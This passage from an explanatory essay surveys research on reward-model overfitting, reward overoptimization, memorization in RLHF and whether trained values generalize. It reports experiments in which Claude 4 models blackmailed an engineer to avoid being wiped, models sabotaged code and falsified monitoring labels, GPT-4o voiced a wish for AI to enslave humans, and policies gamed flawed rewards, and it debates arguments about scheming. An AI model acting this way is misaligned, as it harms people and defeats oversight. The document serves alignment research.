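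In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They scored every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to 54 prompts, including "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and similar questions about the worst thing. They compared the ranks of words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "success", and with communion, such as "love" and "friends".

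For questions about the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. For questions about the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The difference was medium-sized by the usual statistical standard. Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, while Llama-based models averaged 3.67 and 2.33. Two of the reward models were trained by the same developer on the same preference data, yet the Gemma-based one gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and the Llama-based one to versions of "Freedom".

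Christian and colleagues found the same split in the probabilities of the underlying language models, both before and after instruction tuning. They also compared instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models of different sizes, treating the difference in log probabilities as an implicit reward. In all 21 combinations, "Freedom" scored higher for the Llama models and "Love" for the Gemma models, and the gap mostly grew with model size. They also trained their own reward models with the same settings but different sources and amounts of preference data, and the difference was surprisingly durable.

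One-word answers are a narrow test, and neither preference is an error. But the results show that identical comparisons can produce reward models with different values. Choosing a base model therefore partly determines the reward model's values on questions the comparisons barely cover.

### Removing one shortcut can strengthen another

Developers who discover a length bias often try to remove it directly, but this may not help if other shortcuts remain. We can add a fourth feature to the example, how confident a response sounds, which usually correlates with length. Ordinary pairs now differ by 3 in length, 2 in confidence and 1 in quality. The exception differs by −3 in length, −2 in confidence and 1 in quality, and has a private mark of 10.

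| Features available | Weight on length | Weight on confidence | Weight on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Without length | – | 0.39 | 0.22 |

Removing length doubles the weight on quality but almost triples the weight on confidence. The model still ranks a new pair wrongly if the better response is less confident.

Lamparth and colleagues observed such a shift in a policy whose reward model stayed fixed. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against an existing reward model and subtracted 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. Responses became shorter, as intended, but the policy expressed more confidence and became less accurate on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions. Its accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU did not change. The same training without the length penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty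 caused the shift.

Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, and prove that testers cannot distinguish it from a successful correction by scoring a fixed set of responses, even if they know the true reward. The difference appears only in the responses the newly trained policy writes. They therefore recommend measuring confidence, sycophancy and other features in those responses, not just the feature the correction targets. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough evidence to rule out a substitution.

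### Whether simplicity favors the intended values

Researchers often describe implicit bias as a preference for simple functions. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, argue that this preference could work against alignment, because human values involve many contingent rules and edge cases, and a heuristic that gets most training cases right may be much simpler.

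Their argument uses singular learning theory, which describes how Bayesian learning behaves in models such as neural networks. A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every region of possible weights and updates these probabilities as data arrives. After n examples, the negative logarithm of the probability of a region around a solution u is, apart from smaller terms and a constant shared by all regions,

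n × (average loss at u) + λ(u) × log n

The number λ(u) measures complexity. It is low when many nearby settings of the weights do almost as well as u. Suppose the intended solution has an average loss that is lower by g but a complexity that is higher by c. The learner then favors the simpler, wrong solution as long as

n / log n < c/g

For example, let c be 10, and suppose the simple but wrong solution incurs one extra unit of loss on 1% of pairs, so that g is 0.01. The wrong solution remains favored until there are about 9,100 pairs. If these exceptions are ten times rarer, it remains favored until there are about 117,000. In both cases, the data must contain roughly a hundred exceptions before the intended solution is favored. The wrong solution can therefore remain favored on large datasets even when the intended one fits the data best.

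Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that this theory describes Bayesian learning, while real networks train by stochastic gradient descent, which may reach different solutions. They cite an experiment on small transformers in which training approached a simpler solution first and a more complex one later, as the theory would suggest. In that experiment, however, the simpler solution generalized while the more complex one memorized, so the preference for simplicity helped generalization.

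The formula also assumes that the shortcut still gets some training pairs wrong. If the network memorizes those exceptions, g is zero and only complexity matters. A length rule with five stored exceptions may well be simpler than an honesty rule, but each exception adds complexity, so a length rule with five thousand may not be. The complexity of the honesty rule also depends on the pretrained network. If that network already represents honesty, the reward model only has to learn to use the feature.

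*Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) questions whether simplicity explains benign interpolation, in which a network fits its training data perfectly and still generalizes well to new data. The classical error bounds depend on the capacity of a whole class of functions, and even a low-capacity class can consist entirely of complicated functions. According to newer explanations, training picks a simple function from an enormous class, where "simple" might mean small weights, smoothness or a short description. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem that connects the simplicity of an individual function to generalization.

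The maximum-margin result might account for why the function gradient descent chooses generalizes. The 2022 survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* explains that gradient descent finds a large margin and that standard bounds then limit the error on new cases. But Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that such bounds use the size of the weights to define another class of functions, and that they are usually too loose to be informative for networks that fit all their data. Even a tight bound would cover only new cases from the same source as the training data. In the worked example, the length rule at s = 10 has a larger margin relative to the size of its weights than the pure quality rule does, but it would still fail on every new exception.

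They also object that the simplicity of a single function depends on how one describes it. The worked example has this problem too. If the network recorded length in units three times as large, the two kinds of pair would be (1, 1, 0) and (−1, 1, 10). The responses would be the same, but the maximum-margin weights would be (0.49, 0.51, 0.10), and the model would rank new exceptions correctly, though only just.

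A preference for simple functions could still work well where the data has simple structure. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider whether the world itself is simple, whether people create simple patterns when they collect and organize data, or whether data has simple structure only in particular domains. When developers collect preference data, clear instructions to raters can make honesty a simple pattern, but the collection process also produces simple patterns unrelated to values, such as the trace of a recruitment wave that Verhoeven and colleagues found.

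Whether the intended rule is easier to learn therefore depends on the particular network and dataset. Developers could test this by adding short, honest answers to the training data a few at a time and counting how many it takes before the reward model ranks new ones correctly.

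## What happens when a policy is trained on an overfitted reward

A policy trained on a reward model can write mostly bad responses even if the reward model ranks almost every held-out pair correctly. Policy training favors whatever scores highest, and a response can score high because it is good or because the reward model scores it too high. The harder training optimizes for this score, the more of the policy's responses are ones with inflated scores.

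Best-of-n sampling is the simplest example. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest learned reward. Suppose the reward model gives 999 of every 1,000 responses their true reward, and these rewards follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The remaining response has a true reward of −3, but the reward model gives it 10. Only 0.2% of random pairs contain such a response, so held-out accuracy barely changes.

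| Responses to choose from (n) | Chance of picking an overrated one | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 7.5 | −0.7 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 10.0 | −3.0 |

Choosing the best of 10 or 100 responses by learned reward improves true quality, because the overrated kind of response rarely appears among them. With 1,000 responses, overoptimization sets in: the learned reward keeps rising, but true quality falls below what it would be with no selection. Reinforcement learning produces the same effect by changing the policy's probabilities. With a penalty of β = 1, the optimal policy for this reward model would write the overrated kind of response about 93% of the time.

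### Measuring the decline

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgments would have cost too much, they replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from Ouyang and colleagues. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They then trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels, optimized a policy against each one, and scored the results with the 6-billion-parameter model.

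They measured optimization by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 when n is 1,000. The gain in true reward, R, followed two formulas:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b · log d)

Here a reflects how fast the true reward improves at first, and b reflects how fast the reward model's errors reduce that improvement. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), though its formula probably fails very close to the starting policy, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it held up to n = 60,000.

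Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the decline came later and was milder. A larger policy gained less from the same reward model but peaked at almost the same distance.

Ordinary noise cannot explain the decline. Suppose the learned reward is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Then

expected gain in true reward = gain in learned reward × V / (V + N)

where V is the variance of the true reward and N that of the noise. If the two are equal, half of every apparent gain is real. Noise wastes effort, but the true reward never falls. A fall requires errors that are much larger than normal noise, as in the table, or errors that grow as the policy leaves the reward model's training data. Gao and colleagues think the second kind is mainly responsible. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may go on rewarding length far beyond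 the point where it helps.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that, more data raised the true reward and reduced overoptimization. Training for four passes over the same data instead of one left the true reward unchanged, while one pass over four times as many comparisons raised it substantially. Gao and colleagues could not find a simple formula for how a and b depend on the number of comparisons.

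### How much optimization the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias proposed such a relation in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. With M comparisons and a policy that may move a divergence of at most K from its starting point, they find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min{log M, K}

They model the true reward of every possible response as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt admits a random share p of all responses. Under these assumptions, two limits apply to any policy.

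- A policy that chooses without information gains nothing on average, and one that stays within divergence K of it can gain at most σ√(2K).
- M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit a given prompt. The data contains no information about the others, so the policy can do no better than find the best of those 2pM. The highest of N normal draws lies about σ√(2 log N) above the mean.

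Together they give

gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The paper also constructs a dataset and a learned reward that come within a factor of about √2 of this limit when K and the amount of data are large.

Additional data raises the limit on the gain only slowly, because the limit depends on the logarithm of the amount of data. If p is 0.01, 300,000 comparisons limit the gain to 4.2σ, and three million raise the limit only to 4.7σ. A developer can also use the formula to decide how far to let the policy move, since K should grow with log(pM). Doubling the data justifies increasing K by only 0.69. Setting K lower than the formula suggests leaves possible gains unused, while setting it higher risks overoptimization.

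In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the true rewards, and the learned reward models had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Each training prompt contributed 300 pairs, and the researchers added prompts to increase the dataset from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They recorded the highest true reward that best-of-n sampling reached on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. For the smallest model, a linear function of √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. For the two larger models, √log M explained 98.9% and 97.2%.

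This is strong evidence that returns diminish steeply, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. Plain log M explained 99.0% for the smallest model. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √log M rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 and is almost linear in log M. Statistical tests did favor √log M for the two larger models when the labels had no noise. All the experiments selected or reweighted responses from one fixed policy, so they did not test how a policy changes under reinforcement learning.

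The derivation also treats the reward model as something close to a lookup table. It assumes that rewards are independent, so a comparison gives no information about any response outside the dataset. The real reward models scored responses to prompts they had never seen, so they must have generalized. The theory therefore doesn't fully explain why its formula fits them.

### Why validation scores can mislead

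A reward model's loss on held-out pairs does not reliably show whether it will hold up under optimization. Gao and colleagues found some weak evidence that models with the same validation loss hold up about equally well, whatever their size and amount of data. But Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, found a counterexample. They trained five 44-million-parameter reward models on the same noiseless labels, changing only the random seed. The model with the highest validation loss did not overoptimize, while others with lower losses did.

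The five models' validation losses differed only slightly, so they gave little reason to prefer any one model. But Coste and colleagues chose among up to 12,500 responses per prompt. The models presumably differed in how they scored the extreme responses found in such a large search, and random held-out pairs contain very few of those.

The mismatch was much larger in simulated robot tasks. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained small reward networks on 52,326 comparisons of robot movements. They then trained one policy on each learned reward and another on the true reward.

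| Task | Reward model's accuracy on test pairs | Policy's success with the learned reward | Policy's success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards scored the bad policies above the good ones, so the failures were not due to weak policy training. In the feeding task, almost all training movements approached the patient's mouth from the front. The reward network learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth, so the robot got a higher reward by moving the spoon behind the patient's head. The two rules agree on nearly all the training movements, so the test pairs could not reveal the mistake.

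Tien and colleagues also measured the distance between learned and true rewards. Rewards learned from noisy preferences were closer to the true reward than those learned from perfect preferences on the training data, but farther from it on the states that the trained policies visited. Some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behavior than models trained on less data with 98.5% accuracy. Training had stopped when the validation loss no longer improved, so a developer taking the usual precautions against reward overfitting would have had no warning of the worse behavior.

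Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found a milder mismatch in language models. A generative reward model, or judge, reads two responses and writes a verdict. For a creative writing task, they took reference verdicts from a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes. They saved a smaller judge at several points in its training and used each version to train a policy. The smaller judge matched the reference verdicts 79.2% of the time after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained the better policy.

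They also compared judges that reasoned before their verdict with judges that answered immediately. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, but policies trained with the immediate judges reached a higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings. The two kinds of judge were trained differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. The reference judge also answered immediately and may have shared preferences with the immediate judges. When another language model compared the best stories from two of the settings, it preferred those from the immediate judges' policies in only 42 of 80 cases. In one of those settings, 94% of the stories from the higher-rated policy opened with the same line, so the reference judge may have been overrating a formula.

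Testing the policy on new prompts doesn't reveal overoptimization if the same reward model scores the responses. Lambert points out that the learned reward then rises on the validation prompts too, and calls overoptimization a problem of measurement, not of generalization. That description fits the policy, which learns to earn reward on new prompts, but the reward model has failed to generalize to the responses the policy now writes.

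### What ensembles, fresh labels and early stopping achieve

An ensemble uses several reward models to catch errors that only some of them make. Coste and colleagues tried combining five models by taking the average reward, the lowest reward, or the average minus a penalty proportional to the variance. An invented example, with a penalty of 0.5 times the variance, shows the difference.

| Response | Rewards from five models | Average | Lowest | Average minus penalty |
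|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Bad, overrated by one model | 1, 1, 1, 1, 9 | 2.6 | 1 | −2.5 |
| Bad, overrated by all models | 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The average still ranks the second response above the good one, but the two cautious methods do not. None of the three methods can detect the last response.

The experiments fit this pattern. With 25% of the labels wrong, best-of-n sampling overoptimized the average reward but not the two cautious ones. Compared with a single reward model, the ensembles improved final true reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced overoptimization, and adding a small penalty of 0.01 for moving away from the starting policy prevented it. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2 to prevent it, which noticeably lowered the true reward.

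The five reward models had the same training data and the same pretrained network, so they would tend to share any shortcut that the data strongly supports. They can still differ in how much they reward it. Some policies trained on a single reward model wrote very long, repetitive answers, while policies trained on the cautious ensembles gave better answers to the same prompts. An ensemble offers less protection against a bias in the raters.

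Fresh labels attack the problem more directly, because raters judge the responses that the current policy writes. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. Suppose a developer splits a total distance d into k equal rounds and trains a new reward model before each one. If a and b stay constant and the distances add up, the total gain is

k · (d/k) · (a − b log(d/k)) = d(a − b log d) + b · d · log k

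With a = 1 and b = 0.3, the gain from a single round peaks at 3.1 when d is about 10 and falls to 2.0 by d = 20. Four rounds of distance 5 each would reach 10.3. Such a large benefit depends heavily on the assumptions, and Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail when the rounds become too short. The extra term leaves a unchanged, so fresh labels do not recover the effort that goes into selecting ordinary noise.

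A policy can still get worse when it trains on new responses if the judge stays the same. Raychev and colleagues had their policies write new responses throughout training but never gave the judge new labels. With one reasoning judge, the policy's rating by the reference judge peaked at 803 and then dropped to 501.

Early stopping limits how much the policy exploits errors in the reward model, but it doesn't correct them. The learned reward can't show when to stop, because it keeps rising after the true quality of the responses has peaked. The developer needs a separate measure, such as human ratings of the policy's current responses. Counting passes through the data is not a safe rule either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, 2024) reports that policies trained with DPO and similar methods often deteriorate before finishing a single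 pass.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the divergence penalty worked much like early stopping. True reward depended on how far the policy had moved, whatever the penalty. They warn that this may depend on the training settings, and a strong penalty can also stop a policy too soon. In a DPO experiment by Raychev and colleagues, reducing β from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the reference judge's best rating from 357 to 1,122 within the range where divergence was measured.

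### Whether memorized examples reach the policy

A policy could, in principle, learn the training pairs that its reward model has memorized. Pappu, Porter and colleagues tested this with about 3,500 synthetic Python programs in *Measuring Memorization in RLHF for Code Completion* (2025). They removed a line from each program and checked whether a model could reproduce it almost exactly when a control model not trained on the program could not.

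| How the model learned from the programs | Share of programs memorized |
|---|---|
| Direct fine-tuning on the missing lines | 17.6% |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on the missing lines | 0.9% |
| IPO, Gemma 2B | 18.2% |
| IPO, Gemma 7B | 19.5% |

IPO, like DPO, uses no separate reward model. The first two rows used a Gemini model, so the comparison with IPO is not exact. IPO also memorized little in a second test, where the missing text was one of 100 invented file paths containing personal names. IPO reproduced 0.6% of these examples, and direct fine-tuning reproduced 50%. Reinforcement learning reproduced none, even though the reward model had clearly learned the file paths, since it scored examples containing them far above the others.

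After reinforcement learning, one model still reproduced between 43% and 47% of the 319 programs it had memorized in earlier fine-tuning, depending on the penalty.

The reward model passed almost none of the individual lines on to the policy, but it did pass on a pattern that many of them shared. When the divergence penalty was very weak, the policy answered every prompt with "#", the symbol that begins a comment in Python. Comments made up 40% to 50% of the lines in the programs, and every missing line in this set had a positive label, so Pappu and colleagues suspect that the reward model had come to associate comments with a high score.

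Tan and colleagues examined the last step, from reward to policy, without a learned reward model. They trained the same small adapter in two ways on data containing secrets, such as a random two-digit code for a fictitious user. Supervised training showed the model each code. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, had the model guess eight answers to each prompt and rewarded any that were correct. The model stored 92% of the bits in the two-digit codes with supervised training and none with GRPO.

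The model rarely guessed the codes correctly, so it rarely received a reward for them. Even when a code appeared 64 times in the data, at most ten of the model's 1,536 guesses were correct. It never guessed an eight-digit identifier correctly, and GRPO stored nothing about those either. The reward was always correct, so a reward model that had memorized every code perfectly could have done no better.

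GRPO stores answers the model often produces. On three-digit addition, which the model could mostly do already, GRPO stored about 57 bits specific to its 2,000 training examples, while supervised training stored about 193. Final accuracy was similar.

A simple calculation shows why a policy is more likely to exploit an error shared by many responses than an error on a single response. Suppose a reward model has memorized one response and overrates it by 10 points, and the policy's chance of writing that text before training is one in a billion. With β = 1, even the optimal policy would write it only about once in 45,000 attempts. Now suppose the reward model instead overrates every long response by one point, and half of the policy's responses are long before training. With the same β, the optimal policy would write long responses 73% of the time. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy would nearly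 always write the memorized text, but training could reinforce that text only after the policy had sampled it, while almost every batch would contain long responses.

Direct methods such as IPO adjust the probabilities of the exact responses in the preference data, without needing the policy to generate a response first. This may explain why they can reproduce much more of that data.

Memorization in a reward model can still affect the policy indirectly. If the reward model has learned a rule that favors long answers, memorizing the exceptions helps it keep that rule. The policy may never write any of the memorized responses, but it will produce long answers often enough for training to reinforce them.

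## Whether trained values carry over to new situations

A policy can behave well on every kind of prompt in its training data and badly elsewhere. Anthropic's Claude 4 models, released in 2025, did so in a set of fictional tests. In one, the model reads a company's emails and learns that an engineer is about to wipe it and is having an affair. The models often threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer backed down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mostly to a gap in the training data. Almost all of Claude 4's training in harmless behavior used chats in which the model only wrote replies, and that training did not carry over to tasks in which it used tools and acted on its own.

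### Training on similar dilemmas and training on reasons

Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 several kinds of extra training and measured how often it then misbehaved in three dilemmas, where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They first trained it on about 10,000 transcripts in which it had not misbehaved in invented dilemmas much like the tests. This reduced the rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. Choosing the transcripts by their scores from Anthropic's reward model worked even less well, probably because the reward model was also unreliable in this unfamiliar setting.

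The researchers then had the model write a new set of transcripts under a temporary instruction to weigh honesty, rules and human authority. They deleted the instruction before training. The model made the right choice in these transcripts, as it had in the first set, but it explained why more often. Training on the new set reduced misbehavior to about 3%.

The most efficient data looked much less like the tests. In it a user faces the dilemma, and the model only gives advice.

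| Extra training data | Size (tokens) | Misbehavior in the three dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good choices | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good choices with reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, more data | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewrite | about 3 million | 19% |

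The last row shows that changing the subject did hardly any good without the rewriting step. In the full procedure, a Claude model drafted each piece of advice and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

Training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehavior in a broader automated audit, where the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Anthropic's released models fit this pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on the similar dilemmas and almost never resorted to blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. Those two models differ in many other ways, so the audit of the experimental models is better evidence.

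A lookup table cannot explain these results, because the test dilemmas were not in the training data. A model that had only stored its transcripts would have kept misbehaving 22% of the time. The drop to 15% is the result closest to memorization. The drop to 3% shows that the model learned something general, but the audit suggests that what it learned, like the length rule, worked only on cases of a familiar type. Kutasov and colleagues did not compare models trained with and without particular transcripts, so their results do not show how much the models stored.

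Another group of experiments started earlier in training. The researchers generated documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well, and trained a model on them as if they were ordinary web text. A large collection of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories were written with blackmail in mind and many described ordinary difficult conversations. The advantage lasted through later reinforcement learning.

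These models could have memorized the constitution in the everyday sense, by learning to recite it without acting on it. Kutasov and colleagues found that models with better recall of the constitution also gave better answers to open-ended questions and resorted to blackmail less. But the models had trained on different amounts of text, which weakens this evidence because more text could improve recall and behavior separately. The lower blackmail rate is more convincing, since the constitution does not directly mention the blackmail tests and being able to recite it would not change whether a model blackmails an engineer.

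Lindsey, also at Anthropic, gave a less favorable account in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Both accounts can be true, because Kutasov and colleagues tried many variants of their data and highlighted what worked best, while Lindsey describes what often happens. The original problem also remains. In July 2026, Anthropic published four case studies in which frontier models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels used for monitoring AI, and coached whistleblowers.

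The effects of training against a single, well-defined failure seem to carry over more easily. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods against ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimized for, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They did better than methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But going from one test of deception to another is a smaller step than going from advice about dilemmas to good conduct in general.

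### Narrow training with broad effects

The effects of training can also carry over much further than intended. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant inserted security flaws without telling the user. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including the claim that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none.

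Neither a lookup table nor a narrow rule would have produced this effect. A rule such as "put flaws in code" fits every training example but would not affect a conversation about the future of humanity. The training also did not make the model misaligned when the user in each example asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class. The model seems to have learned what the examples implied about the assistant's character.

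Kutasov and colleagues found a similar effect in the opposite direction. Training on well-behaved responses reduced misbehavior more when an instruction to be ruthless came before them than when it didn't. Behaving well despite such an instruction is presumably stronger evidence of good character.

Memorization may have limited the damage in the insecure-code experiment. Models trained on only 500 different examples, repeated to keep the number of training steps the same, became much less misaligned. This may be because a network can fit a few hundred repeated examples one by one, while thousands of different examples push it to learn what they have in common. Variety helped in Anthropic's experiments, where adding tools and more varied instructions to chat-based reinforcement learning made misbehavior in the dilemmas fall somewhat faster, although the tools were never useful for the task.

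### The counting argument

These experiments show that the outcome depends heavily on the data, which leaves open what to expect from a system nobody has tested yet. Some researchers have tried to answer that question by counting. *Counting arguments in AI safety* describes the general form: if we draw from a space that contains many more Xs than Ys, and have no strong reason to expect a Y, we will probably get an X. Applied to trained values, the argument runs as follows:

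1. Many different goals would lead a network to behave well throughout its training.
2. Only a few of them are goals that the developers intended.
3. We know of nothing in the training procedure that favors the intended ones.
4. Training will therefore probably produce a network with an unintended goal.

The first two premises are hard to deny, since even the length rule and the honesty rule can fit the same pairs. The dispute is about the third premise and whether the conclusion follows from it.

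The best-known version concerns scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training only as a means to some other end. Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, set it out in a long report. There are "more" possible schemers in the sense that almost any long-term goal could give an AI a reason to behave well until it has more freedom, while an AI that does not scheme needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward.

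Belrose and Pope (2024) reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would show that networks always overfit. Their example is a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums. A function that gets the 992 right can give any of those sums for each of the other problems, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit the data. If training picked one of these at random, each new answer would have a 1 in 19,999 chance of being right, and the chance of getting at least half of the new problems right would be about 1 in 10^185,000,000. Real networks do generalize to new problems, and reward models do better than chance on new pairs.

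Belrose and Pope cite evidence that ordinary training avoids functions that fit the training data but fail on new examples, even though networks can represent them. Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained classifiers with an extra term in the loss that rewarded mistakes on held-out examples. The resulting networks were almost perfect on the training data but close to guessing on new data. Their weights were often near those of a normally trained network that got 98.5% of new examples right.

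Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when we have no reason to prefer one. The probabilities then depend on how we divide up the possibilities. If the options are the lookup table, the length rule and the honesty rule, the honesty rule has a probability of one third. If they are "the intended rule" and "anything else", its probability is one half. If we list every possible way of scoring unseen responses, its probability is close to zero.

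This objection shows that unintended goals are not more likely just because they are more numerous, but it does not show that training favors the intended goal. A reward model that learns the length rule has learned a real pattern in its data, though not the intended one, so it has not simply overfitted.

Belrose and Pope go further and claim that deep learning is strongly biased toward the generalization people want, since it would otherwise have no economic value. But developers also choose their data and fix it when a network generalizes badly, so commercial success does not show how much of the good generalization comes from the training procedure itself. For example, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent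 often ran past it to the end, so training had favored an unintended goal. Placing the coin elsewhere in just 2% of the training levels made this much less common.

### Replies from Hubinger and Carlsmith

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, replied that the addition example counts functions without weighting them by simplicity, and that no serious version of the argument should do this. Researchers usually assign the weights by imagining a computer that runs programs made of random bits, so that a particular program of k bits has probability 2^−k.

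A program that stores the answers to the 992 addition problems one by one takes about 14,000 bits. Such lookup programs can do anything on other problems, but each extra bit of instructions doubles their number and halves the probability of each, so their total probability stays at about 2^−14,000. If a program that adds takes 1,000 bits, it is 2^13,000 times as probable as all the lookup programs together. A weighted count of programs therefore predicts generalization, so the success of real networks is not evidence against such a count.

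For goals, the result depends on numbers that nobody has measured. Suppose the intended goal takes 200 bits to specify, and 1,000 unintended goals that fit the training data take 190 bits each. Together, the unintended goals are then about a million times as probable as the intended one. If the intended goal took 150 bits instead, it would be about a billion times as probable as all the others combined.

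Belrose answered that training does not search over programs of different lengths, because it only adjusts the weights of a fixed-size circuit. Hubinger agreed that program length is a badly wrong model of networks in some respects, and expects more from experiments than from theory on this question. Hubinger's reply preserves the form of the counting argument but makes it depend entirely on which goals are simple for a network to learn. That varies with the network and its data, so the argument alone cannot show which goal a network will learn.

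Carlsmith replies that he had not endorsed the strict version of the argument that Belrose and Pope quote. He prefers a "hazy" version, in which many goals lead to scheming and we do not know which goals training favors, so we should take the possibility of scheming seriously. He compares this to guessing where a stranger named Bob had dinner in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. Chinese is a sensible guess. If we then learn that Bob spent an afternoon playing golf, although the city has far more cinemas than golf courses, we have learned that he likes golf but very little about what he eats.

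That networks do not overfit is evidence about what training favors, but it bears on goals only if training favors the same thing in goals. Carlsmith asks what that would be. It cannot just be acting the same way in training and afterward, since a schemer pursues the same goal in both. If it is simplicity, that might help schemers, whose goals can be very simple.

This seems right about the evidence from overfitting, but it doesn't give a probability. Counting restaurants is reasonable because there is a natural way to tell them apart. Belrose points out that there is no such way to divide up goals, so even the hazy version requires a reason to treat "many goals" as a large share of the possibilities.

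Belrose and Pope also question whether networks have goals that training could get wrong. They see goals as a way to summarize behavior, and think a network just learns many habits that different contexts trigger. Carlsmith objects that people form explicit goals that explain their behavior, as when someone buys a plane ticket because they want to go to New York, and that AIs might do the same. Belrose and Pope acknowledge that even on their view, it is an open question which habits would dominate in unfamiliar situations.

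Hubinger, writing as evhub (2025) in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, nonetheless calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" and says he is worried about future ones.

### Whether wrong values get corrected

A 2026 essay written at the interpretability company Goodfire makes a different argument. It accepts that networks generalize well, but argues that abilities and values behave differently outside the training data, so overfitting is not the main obstacle to alignment.

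The first difference between ability and values arises during training. Almost any task rewards general ability, even one with mistakes in it. A model that learns to fool a faulty grader, for example, may still become more capable. But mistakes in the reward distort a model's values. If raters prefer agreement to sincerity, a model with exactly the intended values will not earn the highest reward, so training will move it away from those values.

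The second difference is in how errors can be corrected after training. Suppose a quirk in the training data has taught a model that answers to problems with logarithms usually start with the digit 2. If the model relies on this when designing a bridge, its results will conflict with other calculations, and it can find and fix the error. Now suppose that training meant to make a model kind has also taught it to make people depend on it. The model may notice this tendency, but no failed calculation will show that it is wrong, so whether the model tries to change depends on what it already values.

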